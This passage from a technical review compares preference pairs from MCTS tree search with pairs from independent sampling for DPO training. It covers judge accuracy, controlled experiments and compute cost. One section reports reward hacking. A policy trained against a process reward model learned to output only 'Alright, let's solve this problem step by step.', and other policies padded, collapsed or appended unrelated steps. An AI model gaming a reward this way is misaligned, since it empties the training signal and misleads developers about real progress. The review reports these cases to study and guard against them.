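The language models that Chen, White and colleagues tried as judges were mostly less than 90 percent accurate. GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct program out of a pair 93.8 percent of the time in grade-school mathematics, but only about 76 percent on the database tasks. Judges have improved quickly since then. On ProcessBench, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reported an F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, a small reasoning model, and both models are now old.

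The 90 percent threshold doesn't apply directly to training data. A search at answer time has to get each question right, whereas DPO averages over thousands of pairs, so random label errors partly cancel but systematic ones don't. The kind of error therefore matters more for training than overall accuracy does.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search guided by a learned scorer starts ahead of plain sampling but falls behind as the search grows. Their search kept the highest-scoring partial solutions and dropped the rest. They measured the share of problems for which each method produced at least one correct solution. On the hardest MATH problems, search guided by a value model led by 7.0 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but trailed by 23.9 points at 32 solutions. That deficit was 32.8 points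 when the training data contained no problems of that difficulty.

In 77 to 89 percent of the failures, the search had found a promising partial solution, but the value model ranked it too low to keep. MCTS is less vulnerable to such errors because its exploration bonus can bring it back to a branch with a low score. But a short search may end before it returns to that branch, leaving the question with no correct answer for the training data. This would happen most often on hard and unfamiliar problems, where training data is most valuable.

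### Scorers under pressure in 2026

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. They then rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so about 43 percent of the gain in reward came from style.

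They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had built from filtered labels. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model gives low scores to steps that contain errors, and this sentence contains none. A high score on ProcessBench therefore does not show that a scorer will remain reliable when a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

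The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could rarely solve an AIME problem, so its low accuracy is not surprising in itself. On easier problems, training with the reward might have produced real improvements first. Training on preference pairs also applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, since both steps in a pair come from a search guided by the current policy, but repeated rounds increase that pressure.

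Policies can also exploit the way a system combines step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that learned to add more and more steps when the reward included the average step score, and others that collapsed their solutions into a single step. Some attempted the given problem and then added unrelated problems they could solve. A search tree that adds up step rewards could favor the same tricks, which is one reason to fix the answer format and remove empty steps before building preference pairs.

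Models that compare whole answers have similar weaknesses. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and compared their average verdict with that of a reference language model. The average verdict differed from the reference model's on 24.3 percent of new comparisons. Among the tenth of comparisons on which the five models disagreed most, the figure was 40.6 percent.

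Disagreement can therefore help identify doubtful pairs, but its AUC for detecting errors was 67 percent, too low to be reliable, and five models with the same weakness will agree on a wrong label. Formenti and colleagues also trained language models to produce pairs on which the scorers disagree, which people could then label to improve the scorers. This raised the share of pairs that were both highly disputed and wrongly judged from 4.4 to 9.6 percent. They have not yet tested whether training on the corrected labels makes the scorers harder to exploit.

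Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a scorer before deployment by training a policy against it, and combining process scores with a check of the final answer. In a search tree, a learned scorer would guide the search and rank the steps, but chosen steps would still come only from paths with a correct answer. The sentence that received full marks from the Qwen reward model would then never appear in the training data as a chosen answer. Detecting flawed arguments that end in the right answer would still require a judge that reads the steps.

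## Do pairs from a tree train better models than pairs from plain sampling?

A fair test trains two copies of the same model, one on pairs from a search tree ("tree pairs") and one on pairs of independently sampled answers ("sampled pairs"), and changes nothing else. This is hard to arrange because the two methods naturally produce different amounts and kinds of data. Five things need to match:

- **The number of pairs.** One tree can give a dozen or more pairs for a single prompt, and extra data often helps regardless of its source.
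- **The prompts.** A search may solve problems that independent sampling doesn't, so the two models can end up training on different problems.
- **The scorer.** If an answer key scores one set and a weak judge scores the other, the result mostly reflects the scorers.
- **The quality gap.** This is how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one.
- **Compute.** Tree search usually takes more of it.

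In one experiment, *Finding the Sweet Spot* changed only which sampled answers it paired, and the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by about 3 percentage points, to 48.18 percent. That gain is larger than most of the differences between trees and sampling reported below. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as a design problem, generating a large pool of answers and then spending a limited labelling budget on the most informative comparisons. Sixty-four answers to one prompt give 2,016 possible pairs, and a baseline that chooses among them carelessly can make a rival method look better than it is.

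"Equal compute" can also mean different things, such as equal tokens or equal running time. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, kept the number of generated tokens per problem comparable across methods. The tree methods still took longer to run, because new branches can't start until the first answers are finished.

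In practice, no test can match all five. The two methods usually need different amounts of compute to produce the same number of pairs, so a test can usually match one or the other, but not both. In the two most careful comparisons, Kim, Goyal and colleagues matched the number of pairs, and Xie and colleagues matched the compute.

### A controlled test on instruction following

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built 48,000 synthetic prompts, each combining four to six constraints from a list of 23. In one, the model must write a study guide on the American Revolution that opens with a given sentence, has its eighth sentence in capitals, contains exactly seven parentheses and ends with a one-sentence summary. A program checks every constraint, so each answer gets an exact score, such as three out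 of four constraints met.

For the sampled pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 independent answers to each prompt. For the tree pairs, the same model ran a search up to five levels deep, with four candidate continuations at a node and four rollouts from each. Kim and colleagues paired complete answers that rollouts had extended from sibling nodes. The model's self-evaluation helped steer the search, but they selected pairs using only the program's scores.

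They then trained the model with DPO. In each comparison, the two datasets had the same number of pairs, the same number of distinct prompts and the same scores for chosen and rejected answers, though the prompts themselves could differ. They tested the models on IFEval, a standard benchmark of checkable instructions, and on three harder sets of about 500 prompts each, with four, five or six constraints. The test constraints differed from the training constraints. The scores below are the percentage of answers that met every constraint.

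| Constraints per training prompt | Constraints met, chosen / rejected | IFEval, sampled | IFEval, tree | Four-constraint test, sampled | Four-constraint test, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 / 3 | 76.74 | 79.59 | 35.02 | 39.05 |
| 4 | 4 / 1 | 79.24 | 79.48 | 37.49 | 39.16 |
| 4 | 3 / 0 | 80.06 | 79.39 | 39.25 | 39.15 |
| 5 | 4 / 3 | 75.64 | 77.40 | 32.98 | 37.63 |
| 5 | 4 / 1 | 78.95 | 78.63 | 39.40 | 39.21 |
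| 6 | 6 / 4 | 76.09 | 76.26 | 35.68 | 35.81 |
| 6 | 5 / mixture of 1, 2 and 3 | 78.10 | 78.33 | 37.66 | 40.12 |

Kim and colleagues ran 24 such comparisons. On IFEval, the models trained on tree pairs scored higher in 19 of them, but their average lead was only 0.5 points, or about three of the benchmark's 541 prompts. On the harder sets, they scored higher in 63 of 72 results, with an average lead of 1.2 points.

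Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each IFEval comparison were a coin toss, 19 or more wins would happen about once in 300 tries. But the datasets overlap, so the comparisons aren't fully independent. Individual scores are also noisy. The same recipe for tree pairs (four constraints, chosen 4, rejected 1) scored 79.48 on IFEval in one experiment and 78.49 in another.

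The advantage of pairs from a tree is small compared with the gain from DPO itself. The model scored 71.7 on IFEval before DPO and between 74.2 and 80.1 after it, depending on the data. Kim and colleagues conclude that the advantage is "not enough to warrant the complexity of MCTS in ordinary settings".

### Why the tree helps most when the two answers are close

The size of the lead depends on the quality gap. Averaging the published results by the number of constraints that separate the chosen answer from the rejected one gives:

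| Difference in constraints met | Comparisons | Average lead of tree pairs on IFEval | Average lead on the three harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Two | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Three or four | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The likely reason is that two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to their scores. Suppose each answer has 200 words and each broken constraint shows up in five of them. If the answers differ by one constraint, only 2.5 percent of the rejected text is relevant to the label. If they also share their first 150 words, the relevant part is 10 percent of the remaining text. If they differ by three constraints, the relevant part is 7.5 percent without any shared text, so a shared prefix helps less.

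Siblings also tend to have closer scores because they meet or break the same constraints in their shared opening, such as the required first sentence of the study guide. This is probably why, for prompts with five constraints and a perfect chosen answer, the tree gave more pairs with a small score gap and fewer with a large one than independent sampling did.

Matching the quality gap therefore removes a natural advantage of independent sampling, because pairs with a large gap train better models. In a separate experiment with four-constraint prompts, Kim and colleagues kept the chosen answer perfect and varied the rejected one:

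| Constraints met by the rejected answer | IFEval, sampled pairs | IFEval, tree pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.24 | 79.48 |
| 2 | 77.44 | 77.76 |
| 3 | 74.09 | 75.65 |

The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers mattered more than their absolute quality, so the chosen answer didn't have to be perfect. Training on sampled pairs with scores of 3 and 0 gave 79.04 on IFEval, almost the same as training on pairs with scores of 4 and 1.

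*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found a similar pattern with three sets of 5,000 pairs. On one benchmark, pairs with a gap of one point scored 2.0 to 2.6 points below pairs with larger gaps, while a gap of two did about as well as a gap of three or more. The researchers suggest that a judging model's mistakes are less likely to reverse a label when the gap is wide. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues used a program to score and still found that wide gaps were better.

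Mixing pairs with wide and narrow gaps sometimes helped further. With tree pairs from four-constraint prompts, including rejected answers closer to the chosen ones raised the IFEval score from 78.49 to 79.97 for the same number of pairs. With five-constraint prompts, it lowered the score slightly, from 78.88 to 78.47.

In practice, a developer would choose the best recipe for each method rather than match their gaps. Across the 24 comparisons, the best model trained on sampled pairs scored 80.06 on IFEval, and the best model trained on tree pairs scored 79.97. On the three harder sets, the best tree model was ahead by 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8 points. Picking the best of 24 models exaggerates both methods' scores, but there is no sign here that tree search reaches scores that independent sampling can't approach.

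### Is the tree more reliable, or better on hard prompts?

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tree may still be useful for tasks where correctness is hard to measure and a developer can't choose the quality gap precisely, because its results varied less between recipes. Some of their figures strongly support this. When they trained on four-constraint prompts, the eight tree models scored between 38.9 and 39.4 on the four-constraint test, while the sampled-pair models ranged from 35.0 to 39.3.

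With six-constraint training prompts, however, the tree models' results on the same test varied more, from 34.1 to 40.6, compared with 33.5 to 37.8 for the others. All of these experiments used an exact scorer. A noisy scorer would affect the tree's search as well as its labels, so the tree's advantage on tasks that are hard to score is still a conjecture.

Kim and colleagues found that moderately difficult prompts were usually better training material than hard ones, although search might also be expected to help on hard prompts by finding good answers that the model rarely writes. With a gap of three constraints, sampled pairs gave 79.70 on IFEval when they came from four-constraint prompts and 77.83 when they came from six-constraint prompts. Tree pairs gave 78.94 and 78.13.

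On the six-constraint test, trees did not consistently make the hardest training prompts more useful. These prompts lowered the sampled-pair model's score from 14.27 to 12.28 but left the tree model's almost unchanged (14.40 and 14.45). With a gap of two, however, the tree model's score fell from 15.66 to 12.84, a larger drop than the sampled-pair model's. Hard prompts also yield fewer usable pairs, because the model seldom satisfies enough constraints to produce a good chosen answer.

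The main imbalance in the experiment is that the tree used more compute. Drawing more samples probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though. Kim and colleagues tried between 4 and 64 samples per prompt for two of their recipes, and the benefit levelled off at around 32. A developer could use the extra compute on more prompts, but the experiment didn't test this because it kept the number of prompts equal.

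### The comparison at similar compute

Xie and colleagues compared their method with training on whole-answer pairs, using Mistral-7B. Both versions sampled new answers from the current policy throughout training, used answer correctness and self-evaluation as scores, and had a comparable compute budget. A third version took all its tree pairs from the original model. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions that require common-sense knowledge.

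| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Tree pairs from the original model | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Whole-answer pairs from the current model | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Tree pairs from the current model | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| The same, with ground-truth solutions | 81.8 | 34.7 | not reported | not reported |

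The tree pairs beat whole-answer pairs by about one point on GSM8K and ARC-C but trailed them by 0.7 on MATH. On ARC-C, using new data mattered much more than using a tree. Replacing old tree pairs with new ones added 5.6 points, while replacing new whole-answer pairs with new tree pairs added 1.1.

CSQA is the exception, with a lead of 11.7 points. Whole-answer training did unusually badly there, worse even than training on tree pairs from the original model. Xie and colleagues don't explain this difference specifically, but they report that fine-tuning the model to answer directly, without any reasoning, scored 79.3, higher than every version of preference training. They suspect that the model lacked some of the knowledge it needed and that longer reasoning gave it more chances to go wrong. The lead may therefore depend on how each method changed the model's reasoning on this kind of question,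 so it is weak evidence for an advantage elsewhere.

On MATH, tree search did better only when Xie and colleagues gave it ground-truth solutions. They argue that errors in the step labels had been hiding the benefit of step-level training, which fits the large rise in label accuracy described earlier. But their results table has no whole-answer model that was also given the solutions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between 34.7 and 32.9 comes from the tree and how much from the better information.

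This comparison is closer than Kim and colleagues' to the choice a developer with a fixed budget faces. It is less useful for explaining the result, because the two versions differ in how they find answers, how they label them and how much text paired answers share. It also doesn't match the two versions on the quality gap within pairs.

### Is it the search or the shared text?

A tree could improve training in two ways. The search might find better answers and label steps more accurately, or the pairs might work better because their members share a prefix. If most of the improvement comes from the shared prefix, a developer could get it without MCTS.

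*Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* comes close to separating these explanations because it compares pairs of complete answers with pairs of single steps from the same trees. In the results given earlier, the single-step pairs led by 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K and trailed by 0.2 on MATH. So most of the usual advantage of tree pairs can appear without any difference in the search, although the paper didn't match the number of pairs.

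*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* reports a somewhat larger lead over DPO on whole solutions, 0.8 to 3.8 points even without its matching term. But this version isn't plain DPO on tree pairs. The value model shares nearly all its weights with the policy, so training the value model to rank steps can also change the policy's output.

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of long-form writing, found almost no advantage from the tree alone. It used 2,500 instructions and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score the text on seven criteria. For the baseline, the model wrote four complete answers to each instruction, and the best one became the chosen answer. For the tree version, MCTS produced pairs of passages that followed the same opening, with one pair from each of up to four levels. Both versions also included the same general preference dataset.

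In the full method, the judging model also wrote a critique when a chosen passage had a low score, and the policy rewrote the passage. Ping and colleagues also trained models without this step, which shows what the tree contributed by itself. The length score measures how closely an answer matched the requested length, and GPT-4o judged quality.

| Training | Llama, length | Llama, quality | Qwen, length | Qwen, quality |
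|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 83.12 | 85.10 | 79.51 | 85.08 |
| Sampled pairs | 85.55 | 85.66 | 81.30 | 85.07 |
| Tree pairs | 85.45 | 86.27 | 81.77 | 85.12 |
| Tree pairs with critiques | 87.38 | 88.28 | 83.54 | 88.54 |

Models trained on the tree pairs and on the sampled pairs performed nearly the same, although the tree could supply up to four times as many pairs per instruction. Most of the improvement came with the critiques. Ping and colleagues credit step-level supervision for their method's success, but they didn't try adding critiques to the sampled pairs, so it is unclear how much the step-level format mattered.

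If the benefit comes from shared text, other ways of making similar pairs should help too. *SPaR* (2024) tests one method, which starts with an answer that breaks an instruction and searches a tree of possible revisions until it finds one that complies. The failed answer and the successful revision form a pair. The search is breadth-first or depth-first, without the visit counts or selection rule of MCTS, and the two answers need not begin with the same words. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the paired answers had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for independently sampled pairs.

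The researchers first tested the idea on artificial tasks. In one, the model had to write a story that began and ended with given sentences. The rejected answer lacked one of these sentences. Training worked well when the chosen answer told the same story with the missing sentence restored, but when the chosen answer told a different story, training made the model worse at the task than before.

In the other task, the model had to write a letter a certain number of times, in capitals or lowercase. The rejected answers were in lowercase and had the wrong number of letters. When the chosen answers were in capitals, the model quickly learned to use capitals and was slower to learn to count. These examples show how an irrelevant difference can mislead DPO, but they exaggerate the danger in ordinary data. In the letter task, the irrelevant difference was the same in every pair, whereas many of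 the accidental differences between independent samples should average out over thousands of pairs.

The effect was smaller with real instructions, but in the same direction. Leaving out the revision pairs lowered the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 3.1 points, and leaving out only the tree search lowered them by 0.8 to 2.0. *SPaR* notes that the version without tree search may have had fewer pairs and fewer difficult examples, so the second drop may partly reflect that difference in data.

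*Marco-o1 v2* also takes pairs from MCTS but recommends that the two answers share as little of their opening as possible, on the grounds that too many overlapping tokens can weaken DPO. An identical opening cancels out of the plain DPO loss, so it can't weaken DPO directly, but similar text after the branch might. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the length of the shared opening, so their results don't show how much sharing is best.

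### What the comparisons support

The table lists the tests that come closest to comparing MCTS pairs with pairs of whole answers. Leads are in points, and a negative lead means the whole-answer pairs did better.

| Work | Matched | Not matched or not reported | Lead of tree pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Number of pairs and prompts, scorer, quality gap | Compute | Average of 0.5 on IFEval and 1.2 on harder sets |
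| Xie and colleagues, without ground-truth solutions | Types of score, approximate compute | Number of pairs, quality gap | −0.7 to 1.1, and 11.7 on CSQA |
| *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* | Search trees | Number of pairs, quality gap | −0.2 to 2.0 |
| *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* | Starting model | Loss, number of pairs, compute | 0.8 to 3.8 |
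| Ping and colleagues, without critiques | Source of instructions, judging model | Number of pairs, compute | −0.1 to 0.6 |

Most of the leads for tree pairs are between zero and two points. The test with the tightest controls on the data found a lead near the lower end, and the larger leads come from tests that changed more than the source of the pairs. A developer who can score complete answers reliably and choose pairs with a wide quality gap has little reason to expect much from MCTS. The case for MCTS is stronger when good and bad answers are hard to separate by a wide margin, which is where Kim and colleagues found the largest benefit.

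The evidence also suggests that shared text is the main source of the benefit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the program scored complete answers, so the tree had no advantage in labelling, yet its pairs still did better when the gap was small. The experiment with identical trees and the revision pairs in *SPaR* support the same explanation. The search may still contribute, because it affects which answers are available to pair.

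None of the tests in the table includes a control in which a program cuts an ordinary sampled answer at a random line, samples several new continuations and pairs the best with the worst. These pairs would share a prefix, but making them wouldn't require visit counts, a selection rule or Q values. If they trained models as well as MCTS pairs did, the search would add nothing. The Phi-4 developers did make pairs with shared prefixes without MCTS, but their ablation didn't isolate the effect of the prefix.

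*Long Live The Balance* (2026) runs this kind of control for reinforcement learning. It compares independent sampling with four kinds of branching: random, at every step up to a fixed width, at the most uncertain token, and guided by the paper's own score. Testing the same five conditions with DPO would be informative, especially if each produced the same number of pairs with the same quality gap.

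The effect of model size is also unknown. All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none is a recent reasoning model. *SPaR* applied its method to a 70-billion-parameter model but ran its ablations on the 8-billion one. Kim and colleagues say the number of configurations made larger experiments impractical. A stronger model might write good answers so often that search adds little, or it might estimate its own progress well enough to make search more useful.

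## What does the search cost?

Most of the text that a tree search generates never reaches the training data. A fair measure of cost divides all the computation by the number of usable pairs, and so includes the trees that yield none. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* gives a formula for the computation spent on one prompt:

$$C = 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

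- $P_{\text{policy}}$ and $P_{\text{eval}}$ are the numbers of parameters in the policy and in the model that scores its text.
- $T_{\text{policy}}$ and $T_{\text{eval}}$ are the numbers of tokens the two models process.
- $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the cost of running an answer key, a set of tests or another checking program.

The factor of 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The survey proposes the formula for search at answer time. For preference data, the cost also has to be divided by the yield:

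$$\text{cost per pair} = \frac{C}{y\,m}$$

Here $y$ is the share of trees that yield at least one pair, and $m$ is the average number of pairs from those trees.

### A small tree and 64 samples

An invented example compares a small tree with 64 independent samples, under these assumptions:

- The policy has 7 billion parameters. The prompt has 200 tokens, and every answer has 256, in four steps of 64.
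- The search expands one node on each of four levels, with four candidates each time, and runs eight rollouts from every unfinished candidate. (A real MCTS would spread its rollouts unevenly.)
- An answer key checks the answers at no cost.
- The model reads each shared prefix only once.
- With either method, 80 percent of prompts yield pairs. A productive tree gives three pairs. The samples give one, the best answer against the worst.

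The 16 candidate steps take 1,024 tokens. The rollouts take another 12,288, because each of the first three levels has 32 rollouts, and each rollout generates the remaining 192, 128 or 64 tokens, depending on the level.

| | Tree | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate steps | 1,024 | none |
| Rollouts or whole answers | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Prompt | 200 | 200 |
| Total tokens | 13,512 | 16,584 |
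| Average pairs per prompt | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Tokens per pair | 5,630 | 20,730 |
| Operations per pair | 79 trillion | 290 trillion |

The 64 samples use almost four times as many tokens per pair as the tree only because they yield a single pair. If half of the answers are right, they can yield 32 pairs without using any answer twice, at about 650 tokens each. A developer who wants one pair per prompt could also stop at four samples, which have an 87.5 percent chance of including both a right and a wrong answer, so a pair takes about 1,400 tokens. Larger samples help mainly when the scores are graded and the developer wants a wide quality gap.

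Training on the pairs also takes compute. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of tree-shaped sampling for reinforcement learning, counts 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. Two whole answers with their prompts come to 912 tokens, so one training pass over the pair takes as much compute as generating about 2,700 tokens, which is about twice the compute needed to make the pair from four samples.

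### What papers leave out

The survey's reporting scheme covers four quantities: the compute used by the policy, by evaluation and by verification, and the elapsed time. According to the survey, nobody can fairly compare the published methods at equal compute without running them again. Many papers use a reward model without reporting how many tokens it processed. Their hardware ranges from A100 clusters to consumer graphics cards, and their baselines from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters.

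An estimate that leaves out the evaluator can miss most of the compute. Suppose that, in the example, a 7-billion-parameter judge replaces the answer key and reads every finished answer with its prompt. The tree produces 100 finished answers, so the judge reads 45,600 tokens, more than three times what the policy processed. For the 64 samples, it reads 29,184. The tree now uses more compute per prompt than the samples do, and evaluation accounts for 77 percent of the tree's total. The survey suggests that an evaluation share of 20 to 30 percent usually works well.

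*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) counts every token a method generates, including critiques and self-evaluations that never appear in the final answer. It leaves out elapsed time, which depends on the hardware and on how much work runs in parallel. But a search that uses fewer tokens may not be faster. Zhang and colleagues' new selection rule cut the tokens in a search by 22 percent for one model and 42 percent for another, but elapsed time stayed about the same.

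A model's parameter count can also be a poor guide to how long it takes to generate data. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) measured how long models of different sizes took to write 24,248 rejected answers to coding prompts. A model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 1.22 hours on an H100 processor, and one with 14 billion needed 2.37 hours. The larger model has 28 times as many parameters but took only about twice as long, partly because the smaller one wrote longer answers.

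Papers rarely report the compute used to develop a method. *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024) is an exception, listing about 800 GPU hours of algorithm development and parameter tuning before the main experiments. The survey's scheme also leaves out this compute, as well as the compute used to train an evaluator.

### What drives the cost up

Rollouts account for 91 percent of the tokens in the example tree, and cleaner labels require even more of them.

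If the steps stay the same size, the number of tokens the search generates grows faster than the length of the answers, because there are more nodes to test and each rollout is longer. With answers 16 times as long, at 4,096 tokens, and steps of 64, the example tree would have 64 levels and generate about 4.1 million tokens, roughly 310 times as many as before. Drawing 64 independent samples would take only 16 times as many tokens, or about 262,000. With steps of 1,024 tokens, the tree would again have four levels and generate about as many tokens as sampling, but it would locate mistakes much less precisely. This matters for reasoning models, whose answers often run to many thousands of tokens.

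MCTS is also hard to run in parallel, because each selection depends on the results so far. If the example search ran its 96 rollouts one after another, it would generate 12,544 tokens in series, while the 64 samples could run in parallel in the time it takes to generate 256 tokens. A data-generation run can make up for much of this by searching many prompts at once, provided the processors have enough memory for all the search trees.

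Tree search can take far more compute than generating a single answer. *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* reports that Llama-3 70B took about 7 GPU hours on block-stacking puzzles when it wrote one chain of reasoning per puzzle. With the same model, an earlier MCTS method took about 420 hours, and the paper's more efficient version took 280. The much larger Llama-3.1 405B took 75 hours to write single chains. These searches ran at answer time, but building trees for training data involves the same kind of work.

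Finally, some prompts yield nothing. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, then $n$ independent answers include both a right and a wrong one with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The chance that eight answers to a question include both a right and a wrong one, which a preference pair requires, is 99 percent when the policy's success rate is 0.5, 57 percent at 0.9 or 0.1, and 15 percent at 0.98 or 0.02. As the policy improves over several rounds, more of its prompts become too easy, so each pair takes more compute unless the developer adds harder prompts.

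### What brings it down

A language model computes intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them to predict later tokens. If a program caches the results for a prefix, every branch from that prefix can reuse them. Without the cache, the totals in the example would rise to 49,536 tokens for the tree and 29,184 for the samples, so the tree would use 70 percent more tokens than the samples instead of 19 percent fewer.

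Branching also reduces the amount of text to generate. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, each tree had 12 finished answers but used about as many tokens as eight answers generated separately.

A value model can score a step without any rollouts. If a 7-billion-parameter value model read each candidate in the example once, with its own cache, the two models would process a total of 2,448 tokens instead of 13,512. But the developer has to train the value model first and accept its errors.

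**Filtering prompts.** *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 150 problems and kept the 50 problems with mixed results. Two thirds of the answers only ruled out problems, but sampling a plain answer takes few tokens compared with building a tree. If only 40 percent of prompts yielded pairs, building a tree for every prompt would take about 34,000 tokens per productive tree. Sampling eight answers per prompt first, and searching only the productive prompts, would take about 19,000 if the filter made no mistakes. In this example, such a filter saves tokens whenever fewer than about 85 percent of prompts are productive.

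*RPM-MCTS* (2025), a method for writing code, used about 15 percent fewer tokens than an earlier MCTS method. It filters out similar steps, scores steps against a knowledge base, and runs the code to keep the steps that pass. The 15 percent figure combines all three changes, so it doesn't show how much filtering out similar steps saves on its own.

*MASPRM* runs 40 trials per tree and keeps at most eight preference pairs, so each pair takes at least five trials. A higher limit would reduce the number of trials per pair, but it would also let in many near-duplicates, such as the same action in a different format. The number of trials needed to get the same amount of useful information would therefore fall more slowly.

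### FastMCTS: keeping the rollouts

Standard MCTS throws away the text of a rollout once it has the score. *FastMCTS*, published in February 2025, keeps every step of every rollout as a node, so that later trials can branch from it. It makes two further changes to the selection phase:

- **Adaptive stay.** The search can stop at a node and branch there instead of continuing to a leaf. It does this when the node's success rate is very high, to collect varied solutions, or very low, to find at least one correct solution.
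- **Dynamic exploration.** The search multiplies the exploration constant in the UCT formula by the node's success rate. It therefore explores more widely from promising nodes and sticks to the best known branches elsewhere.

The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write the solutions and judge them, including the intermediate steps. They compared the method with rejection sampling on 46,000 English and 50,000 Chinese mathematics problems, and both methods generated similar numbers of tokens.

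| | English, sampling | English, FastMCTS | Chinese, sampling | Chinese, FastMCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per problem | 27,800 | 26,200 | 18,200 | 17,400 |
| Correct solutions per problem | 3.46 | 5.88 | 8.15 | 13.70 |
| Tokens per correct solution | 8,030 | 4,460 | 2,230 | 1,270 |

Tree search used about 45 percent fewer tokens per correct solution, but many of those solutions share their opening lines, so they contain less distinct text. The token counts also leave out the tokens that the judge model processed, although that model was as large as the policy.

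In an ablation on 300 competition problems, each method generated 25 solutions per problem. FastMCTS averaged 7.95 correct solutions, only 10 percent more than the 7.22 from rejection sampling. Its advantage is larger when both methods use the same number of tokens, so most of that advantage probably comes from reusing text, not from better choices of where to search. Without the two changes to selection, the tree search solved 55.9 percent of the problems, fewer than the 61.3 percent for plain sampling.

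FastMCTS takes up to five pairs from each tree, either of single steps or of whole branches. In a step-level pair, the rejected step is one that the search has tried several times without success, and the chosen step is a sibling that led to a correct answer. The two datasets gave 152,000 and 215,000 pairs, though the paper is inconsistent about which count belongs to which dataset. Across both datasets, the search produced an average of 3.8 pairs per problem, and each pair took about 5,700 generated tokens.

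The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 16 correct solutions per problem, then trained the FastMCTS models on the pairs with DPO. They trained separate models on the English and Chinese data. The English score is an average over eight benchmarks, and the other two tests are Chinese.

| Training | English average | Gaokao 2024 | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.7 | 33.3 | 85.8 |
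| Solutions from rejection sampling | 52.7 | 60.9 | 88.8 |
| Solutions from FastMCTS | 55.6 | 62.3 | 89.3 |
| The same, plus DPO on tree pairs | 56.6 | 62.3 | 89.8 |

The abstract reports a lead of 3.9 percent over rejection sampling, which matches the gap between 56.6 and 52.7. But only the FastMCTS model had the extra DPO stage. Without it, the lead is 2.9 points, and 2.2 of those come from six questions on two small competition tests. On the Gaokao, the lead is one question out of 69. DPO added 1.0 point on the English tests, but the paper includes no model trained on pairs from rejection sampling for comparison.

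### Budgets of published searches

| Work | Trials | Candidates per expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 5 for each step of the answer | 5, then 3 |
| *FastMCTS* | 16 per problem | 3, then 2 |
| *MASPRM* | 40 per problem | up to 3 |
| *rStar-Math*, first round | 8 per problem | 5 |
| *rStar-Math*, later rounds | 16 per problem, more for hard ones | 8, then 16 in the last round |
| *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* | 500 per problem | 6 |

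In the largest of these runs, *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 747,000 mathematics problems in each of four rounds, for a total of at least 42 million rollouts. The first round used a policy with 236 billion parameters on 80 H100 processors. The researchers then switched to a 7-billion-parameter policy, which made longer searches practical. From the third round, a trained reward model gave each new step an initial score, so the search no longer needed several rollouts to get a useful estimate. The researchers trained this reward model on the preference pairs, and trained the policy by ordinary fine-tuning on the best solutions.

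In the last round, Guan and colleagues ran 64 more rollouts on each problem that the first 16 had not solved, and up to 128 if necessary. They also built a second tree from a different random seed. The share of olympiad-level problems with a correct solution rose from 62 to 81 percent. About 73,000 problems of all levels remained unsolved after at least 80 rollouts each, nearly 6 million in total. The researchers checked 20 of these problems by hand and found that the answer key was wrong for 19. Checking a small sample earlier could have saved much of that computation.

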